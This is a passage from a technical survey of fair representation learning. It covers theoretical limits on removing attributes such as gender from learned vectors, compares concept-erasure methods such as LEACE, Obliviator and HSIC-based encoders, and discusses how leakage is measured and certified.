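The employer can still choose how to divide the errors between men and women. If it invites 45% of each group, both error rates can be as low as 15%. If it invites 60% of each group, it can judge every man correctly, but it will wrongly invite 30% of the women. If 90% of the applicants are men, inviting 60% of each group produces an overall error rate of only 3%. Zhao and Gordon warn that the overall error can be small even when the error for a minority group is large.

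An error here means a disagreement with the recorded label. If the labels come from managers who underrated women, some of these errors would correct the managers' mistakes. The bound also applies only to demographic parity, not to equalized odds, which a perfect classifier always satisfies.

A similar bound applies when removal is incomplete. If the total variation distance between men's and women's vectors is d, the employer's invitation rates for the two groups can differ by at most d, and the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.30 − d. With a distance of 0.10, the minimum average error falls from 15% to 10%. If the groups are of equal size, the best observer can then guess gender correctly 55% of the time. Each percentage point of observer accuracy above 50% lowers the minimum average error by one point, until the minimum reaches zero at 65% accuracy.

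Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on the Adult census data, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. Without an adversary, the demographic parity gap was 0.189 and the sum of the two groups' error rates was 27.5 points. Giving the adversary a weight of 5 cut the gap to 0.032 and raised the sum only to 29.5 points. Increasing the weight to 50 cut the gap only slightly more, to 0.028, but raised the sum to 36.0 points.

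These results are consistent with the theorem, but it does not explain the rise in error. Complete parity on these data requires the error rates to add up to at least 19.7 points, and the network's error rates exceeded that total even without an adversary. A classifier that already makes many mistakes may be able to approach parity by changing which mistakes it makes, without making more.

### The region of possible encoders

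Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, describe each encoder by how many bits its vectors carry about the task label, I(z;y), and about the attribute, I(z;s). The ideal encoder would keep all the information about the label and none about the attribute. They calculate how close an encoder can come to this ideal, assuming that the input fully determines both the label and the attribute.

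If the encoder leaks nothing, the most task information it can keep is

H(y) − Δ × H(s)

where Δ is the difference in base rates. With equal numbers of men and women and base rates of 60% and 30%, this is 0.99 − 0.30 × 1 = 0.69 bits. A code with only three values reaches this limit. The table shows how it would divide 100 men and 100 women.

| Code | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 qualified | 30 qualified |
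| B | 30 qualified | 30 unqualified |
| C | 40 unqualified | 40 unqualified |

Each code is assigned to equal numbers of men and women, so it reveals nothing about gender. The employer can correctly judge everyone with code A or C. Code B covers 30 qualified and 30 unqualified people, so the employer will misjudge 30 of the 200 applicants whether it invites or rejects everyone with that code. That is an error rate of 15%, the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows.

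At the other extreme, an encoder that keeps all the task information must leak at least I(s;y), the information that the label itself carries about gender. An encoder that outputs only the label leaks exactly this much. In the example, the leak is 0.07 bits, which lets an observer guess gender correctly 65% of the time. Removing those last 0.07 bits means giving up 0.30 bits of information about qualifications.

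An encoder can reach any point on the straight line between these two extremes by choosing at random, for each applicant, whether to output the three-value code or the label, and marking which it used. This gives a test for other encoders. An encoder is suboptimal if

I(z;s) / I(s;y) + H(y|z) / (Δ × H(s)) > 1

The first fraction compares the encoder's leak with the leak from the label alone. The second compares the task information the encoder has lost with the loss that complete removal requires. If the sum exceeds 1, another encoder can keep more task information with the same leak, or keep the same task information with a smaller leak. The encoder is at least as far from the true edge of the region as it is from the line, because Zhao and colleagues did not rule out encoders that do better than the line.

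Zhao and colleagues applied this analysis to the Adult data. A network trained without an adversary carried 0.216 bits about income and 0.092 bits about gender. Adversarial training reduced these to 0.202 and 0.068 bits, so it removed about a quarter of the gender information and little of the income information. The test value, calculated from their figures, is about 5.8 without the adversary and 5.2 with it. They conclude that both representations are strictly suboptimal.

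Much of that distance probably comes from the data. The test assumes that a census record determines a person's income, but people with identical records can have different incomes. Even the network without an adversary captured only about a quarter of the roughly 0.8 bits of uncertainty about income. Zhao and colleagues note that noisy data add an unavoidable error to their bounds, but the edge they plotted for the Adult data does not include that error. The distance therefore does not show how much a better training method would gain.

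For numerical labels and attributes, such as salary and age, usefulness is the share of the label's variance that the representation explains. If the correlation between salary and age is ρ, an encoder whose vectors do not help predict average age can explain at most a share 1 − ρ² of the variance in salary. With a correlation of 0.5, it therefore leaves at least 25% of the variance unexplained. An encoder can reach this limit when the underlying features follow a normal distribution.

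### When the later use is unknown

These calculations require the designer to know who will apply, and a job board that sells vectors to employers may not know this. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every possible population unless it gives everyone the same vector.

This is because a decision rule that accepts some people and rejects others must treat at least one man differently from at least one woman. In a population made up only of men like him and women like her, the demographic parity gap is 1. The three-value code has the same weakness. It contains no information about gender among the original 200 applicants, but if only men with code A and women with code C apply for a later job, everyone's gender can be inferred from their code.

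Lechner and colleagues note that applicant pools vary between university programmes, bank branches and years. They describe the search for a representation that guarantees fairness in all later tasks as "basically a futile effort". But their proof allows the population to change without limit. If each group's distribution of vectors moves by at most 0.05 in total variation distance, the distance between the groups can grow by at most 0.10. A job board could therefore offer a guarantee if it had evidence that its customers' applicants were close enough to the population it studied.

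Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, even when the population stays the same. Suppose an encoder keeps enough information to identify every qualified nurse and every qualified welder. A hostile employer could then use the nursing test to hire welders. Lechner and colleagues prove that the representation can prevent such unfairness in both jobs only if men and women are equally likely to be qualified for each. (The exception is a pair of jobs where everyone is qualified for exactly one of the two.)

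*Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) gives a more positive result for a fixed population. Seven measures of unfairness, including demographic parity, equalized odds and differences in how well scores are calibrated, have upper limits that shrink as the representation reveals less about the attribute and more about the task label. A job board can measure in advance how much the representation reveals about the attribute, but not how much it reveals about the label of a task the board doesn't yet know about. It therefore can't tell beforehand which tasks have a useful guarantee.

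Approving features one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. Lechner and colleagues prove that two features can each be perfectly fair alone and maximally unfair together. The two bits in the exclusive-or example are such a pair under demographic parity. Adding a feature never reduces the harm a hostile employer can do, because the employer can ignore it. If an employer seeks only accuracy, the same feature can make decisions fairer when added to one set of features and less fair when added to another.

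### The functional representation lemma

The three-value code illustrates a general result called the functional representation lemma. For any two variables, such as gender and qualification, there is a third variable that is independent of gender but determines qualification when combined with gender. Code B, for instance, means "qualified" for a man and "unqualified" for a woman.

One way to build such a variable is to give each qualified man a random number between 0 and 0.6 and each unqualified man one between 0.6 and 1. For women, the dividing point is 0.3. The numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, so gender cannot be inferred from them. Anyone who knows an applicant's gender can tell whether the applicant is qualified by comparing the number with 0.6 for a man or 0.3 for a woman. Codes A, B and C are the ranges below 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, and above 0.6.

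As with the exclusive-or bits, extra data can undo the protection. An observer who later learns which applicants with code B were qualified also learns their gender.

Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund (2024), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness*, use the lemma to design representations that leak nothing about the sensitive attribute and carry only a limited number of bits about the input. Such a representation can hold at most H(y|s) bits about the task, the uncertainty about the label y that remains once gender s is known. In the hiring example, this limit is 0.93 bits, but an encoder can keep only 0.69.

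The ceiling can be reached when the label determines the attribute and the limit on bits is loose enough. Suppose a company's staff are spread equally over four jobs, two held only by men and two only by women. The job carries 2 bits of information, one of which is gender. An encoder can keep the other bit by reporting whether a person has the first or second of the two jobs held by their gender. If the limit on bits is tighter, Zamani and colleagues' encoder replaces part of the code with a blank for a random share of people.

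Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, allow a leak of up to ε bits, which raises the ceiling to H(y|s) + ε. They also give a second ceiling for zero leakage, which is exactly 0.69 bits in the hiring example. In that example, a leak of 0.07 bits recovers 0.30 bits of task information, far more than the 0.07 bits the first formula adds to the ceiling.

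These constructions give the encoder more information than it would normally have. To assign the three-value code, it needs each applicant's gender and whether the applicant is qualified, which is what the employer is trying to predict. Zamani and colleagues show that without this extra information, removing an attribute completely can make the encoder useless. Suppose an encoder receives only whether an application mentions a career break, and more women than men mention one. Any output that depends on this fact reveals something about the applicant's gender, so an encoder that leaks nothing must ignore its only input.

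*On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) studies encoders that see only the input. It limits the leak from each vector, because a low average can hide serious leaks. If 3% of applicants receive vectors that fully reveal their gender and the rest receive vectors that reveal nothing, the average leak is only 0.03 bits. For very small leaks, the paper's approximation replaces a difficult optimization with a standard matrix calculation. The approximation fails quickly as the limit rises. At the largest leak in the paper's numerical example, it implies that the representation carries 1.01 bits about the input, which is impossible because the input's entropy is 0.81 bits.

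Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, apply the ceiling to a trained model instead of a representation. A model that contains information about its training labels may have memorized them, so the ceiling limits how much the model can overfit. They also show that the leaks add up when developers repeatedly update a model on the same data. If each of 100 updates reveals at most 0.1 bits beyond what earlier updates revealed, the total leak is at most 10 bits. They use the lemma only to show that some models can reach the ceilings.

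Parity measured on training data holds approximately in the wider population if the model has learned little about the individual people in that data. For example, suppose a model has learned at most 10 bits about the gender and applications of 10,000 people, half of them women. On average, the demographic parity gap in the training data then differs from the gap in the population by at most about 0.08. Limiting only what the model reveals about gender would not be enough to guarantee this, because the model could still have memorized the applications.

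### When removal is free

If the task label and the attribute are independent, the difference in base rates is zero, and so is Zhao and Gordon's bound. Zhao and colleagues point out that an encoder could then output just the label, which keeps all the task information and reveals nothing about the attribute. This again assumes that the input determines the label.

Elazar and Goldberg's main tweet experiments had balanced labels, so the base rates did not force their encoders to leak race, gender or age. Complete removal might still have reduced accuracy, because a tweet does not fully determine which emoji its author used. But the leak they observed resulted from a failure of the training method rather than a trade-off between removal and accuracy. If the encoder had kept demographic information because it was necessary for the task, a properly trained adversary would still have detected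 that information, as the fresh probes did.

In their skewed training data, however, equal numbers of positive and negative tweets and an 80% skew give base rates of 80% and 20%. Complete removal would then require an average error of at least 30% on the training data. The encoder's two training objectives therefore conflict, which may explain some of the extra leakage in those experiments.

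## What can nonlinear probes recover after linear and kernel erasure?

Erasure methods edit the vectors of a finished encoder, which avoids the instability of training an encoder against an adversary. Linear erasure hides an attribute from linear probes, but a small neural network can often still recover almost all of it. Early kernel extensions did little better. Methods from 2025 and 2026 reduce the accuracy of nonlinear probes to close to chance, although a statistical test still detects race in the output of the newest method.

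### What linear erasure guarantees

Iterative nullspace projection, described earlier, deletes one direction at a time until linear probes fail. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs only one step. It makes the groups' average vectors equal, which is enough to defeat linear predictors on any convex loss, as in the exclusive-or example. Belrose and colleagues prove that equal averages are also necessary. For a two-valued attribute, their formula simplifies to

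z′ = z − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, δ is the men's average minus the women's, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the vectors vary together. The fraction measures how far a vector lies towards the men's side, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. Of the many edits that equalize the averages by multiplying the vectors by a matrix and adding a constant, this one makes the smallest mean squared change.

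The four applicants from the earlier example show how LEACE differs from nullspace projection. The qualified man is at (1, 1), the unqualified man at (3, −1), the unqualified woman at (−1, −1) and the qualified woman at (−3, 1). LEACE moves both qualified applicants to (−1, 1) and both unqualified ones to (1, −1), so gender can no longer be recovered from the vectors but qualification still can. One step of nullspace projection neither removed gender nor preserved qualification.

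The guarantee covers only the data used to compute the averages, so a linear probe may still detect a little gender information in new applicants' vectors. It also doesn't apply when the person running the probe already knows the task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that this second gap is unavoidable when the label and the attribute are correlated. Suppose 60% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified. Let m₁ be the average vector of qualified applicants and m₀ that of unqualified ones, and assume each is the same for men and women. The men's overall average is then 0.6m₁ + 0.4m₀ and the women's is 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₀, a difference of 0.3(m₁ − m₀). These overall averages can match only if m₁ equals m₀, and then the vectors are useless to a linear predictor of qualifications. An eraser that equalizes the overall averages must therefore either destroy the linear task signal or leave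 a gender difference among people with the same label.

In the paper's experiments, the hidden attribute was still detectable after LEACE among photographs with the same task label, for all four image models tested. The paper's own variant equalizes the averages separately within each task label. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, because it isn't designed to hide what the label itself reveals about the attribute.

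### Equal averages can hide two circles

Suppose each vector has two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The men's vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and the women's around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. The two groups have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing. Logistic regression finds no useful direction, so nullspace projection deletes nothing either. But z₁² + z₂² is 1 for every man and 4 for every woman, so a probe that can compute this sum identifies everyone's gender.

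As with the exclusive-or pattern, a straight line still beats guessing when scored by accuracy. A third of the women and none of the men have z₁ above 1, so labelling those people women and everyone else men is right 67% of the time.

Real representations can behave similarly. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) studied GloVe word vectors for words that lean male or female. Before erasure, every classifier they tried predicted the direction of the lean with more than 99% accuracy. After linear erasure, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to 54%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 97%.

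### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two vectors are. It gives the same result as converting each vector into a longer list of features and taking the dot product of the two lists. For example, squaring the dot product of two-number vectors is a kernel with the features z₁², z₂² and √2 × z₁z₂. The sum that separates the two circles is a linear function of these features, so linear erasure can remove it in the feature space.

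Ravfogel and colleagues tried to erase gender information using several kernels. They approximated each kernel's features with 1,024 numbers, then alternated between training a linear classifier to predict gender from those features and updating a projection that deleted one direction to make the classifier fail.

Kernel erasure produces a list of features rather than a vector that a model can use, and often no vector has those features. In the circle example, deleting the sum of z₁² and z₂² makes the two features negatives of each other, but two squares can't be negatives of each other unless both are zero. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained another network to edit the original vectors so that their features came as close as possible to those left after erasure.

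The table shows how accurately different classifiers predicted gender from the edited word vectors. Chance accuracy is about 50%. The classifier in the second column uses the same kernel and settings as the erasure, while those in the other columns have their own fixed settings.

| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel and settings | Linear | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
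| Linear | 54% | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 55% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 61% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 65% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 97% |
| Equal mixture of kernels | 49% | 58% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |

Protection hardly carried over to other classifiers. After erasure with one polynomial kernel, a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98% accuracy, and the neural network scored 97% after every kind of erasure. The 49% for the sigmoid kernel is weak evidence of protection, because a sigmoid classifier also scored 49% after plain linear erasure. Results were unreliable even against the same kernel, with standard deviations of 11 to 16 points across runs and settings for the polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace kernels.

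Ravfogel and colleagues explain that changing a kernel or its settings changes the features, so removing the attribute from one set may not remove it from another. A nonlinear probe may also recover the attribute from the same set, as the circles example shows. After the sum of squares is deleted, the remaining features still form two circles, with a radius of 0.71 for men and 2.83 for women. The two groups have equal averages, so linear erasure in the feature space has succeeded, but a nonlinear classifier can still separate them.

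Kernel erasure did little damage to other information. On short biographies represented by BERT, accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 76.9% to 74.2%. But most of the gender information may have survived, as it did in the word vectors, in which case this drop doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by removing all of it.

### Matching whole distributions

Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways, such as their spread. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, therefore try to make the groups' whole distributions match, an approach they call density matching. They measure the remaining difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

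MMD² = average similarity of two men + average similarity of two women − 2 × average similarity of a man and a woman

With a Gaussian kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is zero only when they are identical. LEOPARD trains a projection to minimize the MMD while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. It works better when LEACE removes the linear differences first.

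Saillenfest and Lemberger tested a nonlinear erasure method on about 400,000 biographies covering 28 professions. When they kept 150 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, a neural probe's accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% achieved by always guessing "man". Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method, left similar gender accuracy (56.4%) but reduced profession accuracy to 51.4%.

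LEOPARD did worse than KRaM on tweets, with race accuracy at 57.2% and sentiment accuracy at 70.2%, compared with 53.7% and 73.9% for KRaM. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to their use of a linear projection, which has to delete many dimensions to hide a nonlinear pattern. In the extreme case of the two circles, projecting onto any line leaves the women's values spread over twice the men's range, so the only projection that hides gender deletes both dimensions.

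### Obliviator

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti replaced the projection with neural networks and measured leakage with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). If a vector z and an attribute s are independent, no function of z covaries with any function of s. HSIC adds up the squared covariances over a full set of such pairs of functions, with limits on how sharply the functions can vary. With a Gaussian kernel and a suitable kernel for the attribute, HSIC is zero only if z and s are independent.

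For a sample of n people, the estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K is a table of the similarities between every two people's vectors, L is the same for their attributes, and H is a matrix that subtracts the averages. If the groups are of equal size and L is 1 for two people of the same gender and 0 otherwise, this becomes

HSIC = ¼ × (average similarity of same-gender pairs − average similarity of opposite-gender pairs)

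In the exclusive-or example, men have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), and women have (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose a Gaussian kernel gives points one unit apart a similarity of 0.5. The two points of the same gender are farther apart and have a similarity of 0.25, but each point is also paired with itself, with a similarity of 1. The average similarity is 0.625 for same-gender pairs and 0.5 for opposite-gender pairs, so HSIC is about 0.03. With the dot product, which is a linear kernel, both averages are 0.5, so HSIC is zero and does not detect the pattern.

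For a two-valued attribute, HSIC is proportional to the squared MMD, so Obliviator and density matching measure leakage in essentially the same way. They differ in how they change the vectors and what they are designed to preserve.

Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a small network to transform the vectors, lowering their HSIC with the attribute while keeping their HSIC with the original vectors and the step's input vectors high. If task labels are available (the supervised version), it also keeps HSIC with those high.
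2. It solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the new vectors that correlate strongly with the information to be preserved but have no covariance with the attribute. The values of these functions become the input for a new network in the next round.

The second step brings out task information that the next network might otherwise discard. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without these repeated rounds, accuracy on gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated, and accuracy on gender never fell to chance.

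Akbari and colleagues also tested for leaks more thoroughly than most earlier studies. For every representation, they trained ten probes and reported the highest accuracy. Three were neural networks with different random starting points, and seven were support vector machines (classifiers that separate groups by the widest margin) with different settings. In one experiment, the neural networks scored at chance while a support vector machine reached about 80%. After Obliviator's second step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had been present before this step, but the networks had been unable to learn to use it.

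The main comparison used BERT after fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights for the task. After erasure with the best earlier methods, probes still scored above chance, meaning the score from always guessing the larger group. They were 12 points above it for race in the mention task, 13 for race in the sentiment task and 14 for gender in the biographies. Obliviator brought all three close to chance.

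On the biographies, the supervised version took about five minutes to reduce gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 63%, and another 93 minutes to reduce it to chance.

### How the cost varies

Because Obliviator works gradually, Akbari and colleagues could measure task accuracy at each level of leakage for several language models with frozen weights. GPT-2's trade-off closely matched BERT's, Llama's was better, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's was best. With supervised erasure, profession accuracy from DeepSeek's vectors fell only slightly as gender accuracy reached chance.

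Akbari and colleagues conclude that the drop in profession accuracy after gender is erased reflects how a particular model encodes gender and profession together, not necessarily a real-world link between them. This can be true only of the part of the drop above Zhao and Gordon's minimum, which no encoder can avoid when men and women are distributed differently across professions. DeepSeek's vectors also have 4,096 numbers, compared with BERT's 768, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate what makes gender easier to erase from a representation.

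The results also depend on the data used for erasure. Akbari and colleagues repeated the test on DeepMoji's vectors for tweets, varying the correlation between race and sentiment. With an 80% split, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table shows sentiment accuracy for the unsupervised version.

| Race probe's accuracy | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
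|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Hiding race lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point on balanced data and by almost 15 points on data with an 80% split. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample distorting the HSIC estimate. But some loss is unavoidable on data this skewed, because Zhao and Gordon's bound limits average accuracy to 70% once race is completely hidden.

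### Reconstructing everything except the attribute

The method that Simai and colleagues published in October 2026 also uses HSIC to remove the attribute, but it preserves other information differently. As mentioned earlier, it trains a decoder to reconstruct the language model's vector x from the person's gender, s, and the encoder's output z, which here has 512 numbers. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, s)

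The decoder receives the person's gender as an input, so the encoder does not need to include it in z. Everything else the decoder needs has to come from z.

Their theorem about what z preserves follows from a short calculation. If z is computed from x without noise and is independent of gender, then

I(x;z) = H(x|s) − H(x|z,s)

The last term is the uncertainty about x that remains once z and gender are known. Perfect reconstruction makes it zero, so z retains H(x|s) bits about x. This is the most that any representation independent of gender can retain. If the other information in x is independent of gender, as the theorem assumes, z preserves all of it.

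Without this assumption, a representation that allows perfect reconstruction can still be less useful than the original data. In the earlier example, where the women have less experience on average, the encoder could replace each applicant's years of experience with a rank among applicants of the same gender. If the two groups' ranks have the same distribution, gender cannot be inferred from them, but a decoder that is given each applicant's gender can convert the ranks back into years. If a man and a woman have the same rank, however, an employer who sees only the ranks cannot tell which of them has more experience.

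Simai and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they varied the correlation between the attribute and one of three other variables. A neural probe could not recover the attribute at any setting. The correlated variable became gradually harder to recover as the correlation grew, while the other two remained almost fully recoverable.

The table compares their method with Obliviator on the biographies at similar gender accuracy. Always guessing "man" would be right 53.7% of the time. The ranges cover Obliviator's two versions.

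| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | about 56% unsupervised, 61% supervised |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | about 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

The new method preserved much more profession information in every case, even though it did not use profession labels. Profession accuracy with BERT's vectors is about 80% before erasure, so hiding gender with the new method lowered it by about 6 points, compared with about 19 to 24 with Obliviator. The Llama results do not show how much profession accuracy would fall if gender were completely removed, because gender accuracy was still more than 9 points above chance.

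For each setting, Simai and colleagues trained five versions and reported the one with the best trade-off. They applied the same rule to every method, so it doesn't obviously favour their own, but a developer who trains only one version should expect somewhat worse results. Their DeepSeek results also suggest that erasure lowers task accuracy more than Akbari and colleagues imply. Profession accuracy starts at about 85%, and even the best Obliviator result in this comparison is about 15 points lower.

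### Does accuracy near chance show removal?

Training on a finite sample may not meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not show that Simai and colleagues' trained encoder has removed gender. They also prove that, under some further assumptions, a small reconstruction error means little loss of other information, but this result does not limit how much gender information remains. Akbari and colleagues describe a guarantee for nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

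A small HSIC doesn't guarantee a small leak either. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, −1 for men and 1 for women. With a Gaussian kernel that measures similarity as e^(−distance²), HSIC is about 0.25. If the encoder shrinks the numbers to −0.001 and 0.001, HSIC falls to about 0.000001, although the sign still identifies everyone's gender. Simai and colleagues use similar rescaling to argue against HSIC as a measure of how much information an encoder preserves, and their argument applies equally to leakage. Both their method and Obliviator normalize the vectors during training, which prevents this failure. But patterns much finer than the kernel's width can also produce a small HSIC.

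Different probes can recover different amounts of demographic information from the same erased vectors. Simai and colleagues tried to recover race from their erased vectors for the mention task, where chance is 50.1%. A four-layer neural network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the labels of the most similar training examples, 57.3%. On the biographies, the same three kinds of probe came within about 3 points of chance.

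Simai and colleagues also tested, without training a probe, whether the erased vectors were independent of race. They computed HSIC between the two on new tweets and compared it with the values obtained after shuffling the race labels. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size. If the vectors and race were independent, the test would falsely detect dependence in about one sample in 20.

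| Tweets per sample | Mention task: samples showing dependence | Sentiment task: samples showing dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

In samples of 5,000 tweets, the test detected dependence on race far more often than chance would explain, so the encoder had not fully removed race. The remaining dependence was much weaker than in the original vectors, where the test detected it in every sample of 1,000. Simai and colleagues emphasize that detecting the remaining dependence takes thousands of examples. That would be some protection against a buyer with a few hundred labelled vectors, but not against one with hundreds of thousands.

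For stronger evidence, Akbari and colleagues measured their probe's accuracy on its own training data. A flexible network can usually memorize its training examples if their vectors are far enough apart. After Obliviator, a network with five hidden layers scored close to chance even on these examples, which suggests that the two groups' vectors had become thoroughly mixed. But they acknowledge that some classifier could probably still separate the points in a finite sample. The result therefore depends on how flexible the probe is.

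Knowing how the vectors were altered can also help an attacker. Simai and colleagues tested this on a language model's internal states, using toxicity instead of a demographic attribute. An earlier method, which matches the groups' averages and covariances, reduced the accuracy of newly trained probes from 86.8% to 71.3%. When the researchers reversed the method's transformation and trained new probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%, so almost all the information remained and anyone with the published formula could recover it. The researchers' own encoder compresses the states and has no exact inverse, so this attack does not work on it, but newly trained probes still identified toxicity with 77.1% accuracy.

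## Which methods can prove an upper limit on leakage?

If a probe fails to recover gender, that proves only that one classifier failed. A job board that sells vectors to employers needs a certificate, a proven upper limit on leakage or unfairness that holds for every classifier an employer might train. The most complete certificates so far come from a method that sorts applicants into a limited number of cells and counts the men and women in each. Methods that produce more detailed vectors have weaker proofs, which depend on the data's distribution being estimated accurately or on the trained adversary being the best possible.

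### From guessing gender to unfair decisions

If B is the highest balanced accuracy any observer can reach when guessing gender from the vectors, then no decision based on the vectors alone can have a demographic parity gap above 2B − 1.

The proof treats the employer's decision as a guess about gender, with "man" for everyone invited and "woman" for everyone rejected. The balanced accuracy of this guess is

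½ × (share of men invited + share of women rejected) = ½ × (1 + share of men invited − share of women invited)

The difference between the two invitation rates is therefore twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. If the employer invites women at a higher rate than men, the same argument works with the guesses swapped. No guess can have a balanced accuracy above B, so the gap cannot exceed 2B − 1. For example, if an employer invites 60% of the men and 45% of the women, the balanced accuracy is (60% + 55%)/2 = 57.5%, and the gap is 2 × 0.575 − 1 = 0.15.

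Madras and colleagues proved this limit, but stated it in terms of the total variation distance instead of an observer's accuracy. It cannot be lowered, because an employer who invites exactly the people the best observer labels as men produces a gap of 2B − 1.

Nobody can calculate B for an ordinary neural network. The best observer guesses whichever group is more likely to produce a given vector, so calculating B requires knowing how likely each group is to produce it. An ordinary network can map many different applications to the same vector, and adding up all their probabilities is impractical. A trained probe's accuracy is not an upper limit, because a better classifier could exceed it.

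### Upper bounds on information

Moyer and colleagues replaced the adversary with an upper bound on the mutual information between the vector and the attribute. Their derivation starts from

I(z;s) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|s)

This holds because the encoder computes z from the application x and random noise, so gender adds nothing to what x already reveals about z. The last term, H(x|s) − H(x|z,s), is the information that z gives about the application to someone who already knows the applicant's gender.

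To estimate H(x|z,s), they train a decoder to reconstruct the application from the vector and the applicant's gender. The decoder's average loss cannot fall below H(x|z,s), just as an adversary's loss cannot fall below H(s|z). Substituting gives

I(z;s) ≤ I(z;x) + decoder loss − H(x|s)

A poor decoder makes the leak look larger than it is, which is a safer mistake than making it look smaller, as a poor adversary does. Minimizing the bound pushes the encoder to compress the application while allowing the decoder to reconstruct it. The encoder can drop gender because the decoder receives it separately, as in Simai and colleagues' later method.

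Moyer and colleagues compared their method with Xie and colleagues' adversarial training and with the variational fair autoencoder, an earlier method that penalizes differences between the groups' vectors. They trained fresh probes on the finished vectors. The German credit data cover 1,000 people and the Adult census data about 45,000.

| Method | German: probe's accuracy on age | German: accuracy on credit | Adult: probe's accuracy on gender | Adult: accuracy on income |
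|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger group | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.5% | 75.2% |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 71.7% | 72.0% | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial training | 81.1% | 69.5% | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Moyer and colleagues' method | 69.8% | 71.0% | 77.6% | 84.2% |

Moyer and colleagues consider the methods roughly equivalent on the German data. Their own vectors hid age there but predicted credit only 1.5 points better than a constant guess. On the Adult data, their method leaked much less gender information than the other two and predicted income at least as well, but the probe still predicted gender 10 points better than always guessing "man".

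The bound does not provide a certificate because it contains H(x|s), the uncertainty about an application once gender is known, and nobody knows its value. H(x|s) is a fixed property of the data, so it doesn't affect training. Suppose I(z;x) is 3 bits and the decoder's loss is 5 bits. If H(x|s) is 7.9 bits, the leak is at most 0.1 bits. If it is 7.2 bits, the leak could reach 0.8 bits, which is most of the 1 bit that gender contains when the groups are equal in size. A ceiling of 1 bit or more would be useless because it holds for every representation.

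Gupta and colleagues avoided the unknown term, H(x|s), by estimating I(z;x|s) directly. They trained a scoring function to pick out each record's own vector from several vectors in the same demographic group. The better the function does this, the more information the vectors must contain about the records beyond the group. This contrastive method gives a lower bound on I(z;x|s), and therefore an upper bound on the leak.

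They also proved that a small leak guarantees a small demographic parity gap. For groups of equal size and a small gap Δ, their formula is approximately

I(z;s) ≥ 0.18 × Δ² bits

To guarantee a gap of at most 0.20, a developer would have to reduce the leak to about 0.007 bits. This is stricter than necessary, since the single digit in the first worked example leaked about four times as much, 0.03 bits, and allowed a gap of exactly 0.20. Most of the difference comes from one step in the proof, which limits the gap by the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' probabilities. Half that sum, the total variation distance, would also be a valid limit, and using it would permit about four times as much leakage for the same guarantee.

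Gupta and colleagues' vectors were more useful than those from Moyer and colleagues' method. On a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy across a range of parity gaps, they scored 0.307 on the Adult data, compared with 0.182 for Moyer and colleagues' vectors. On the Health data, which contains insurance records of about 51,000 patients, the scores were 0.319 and 0.191.

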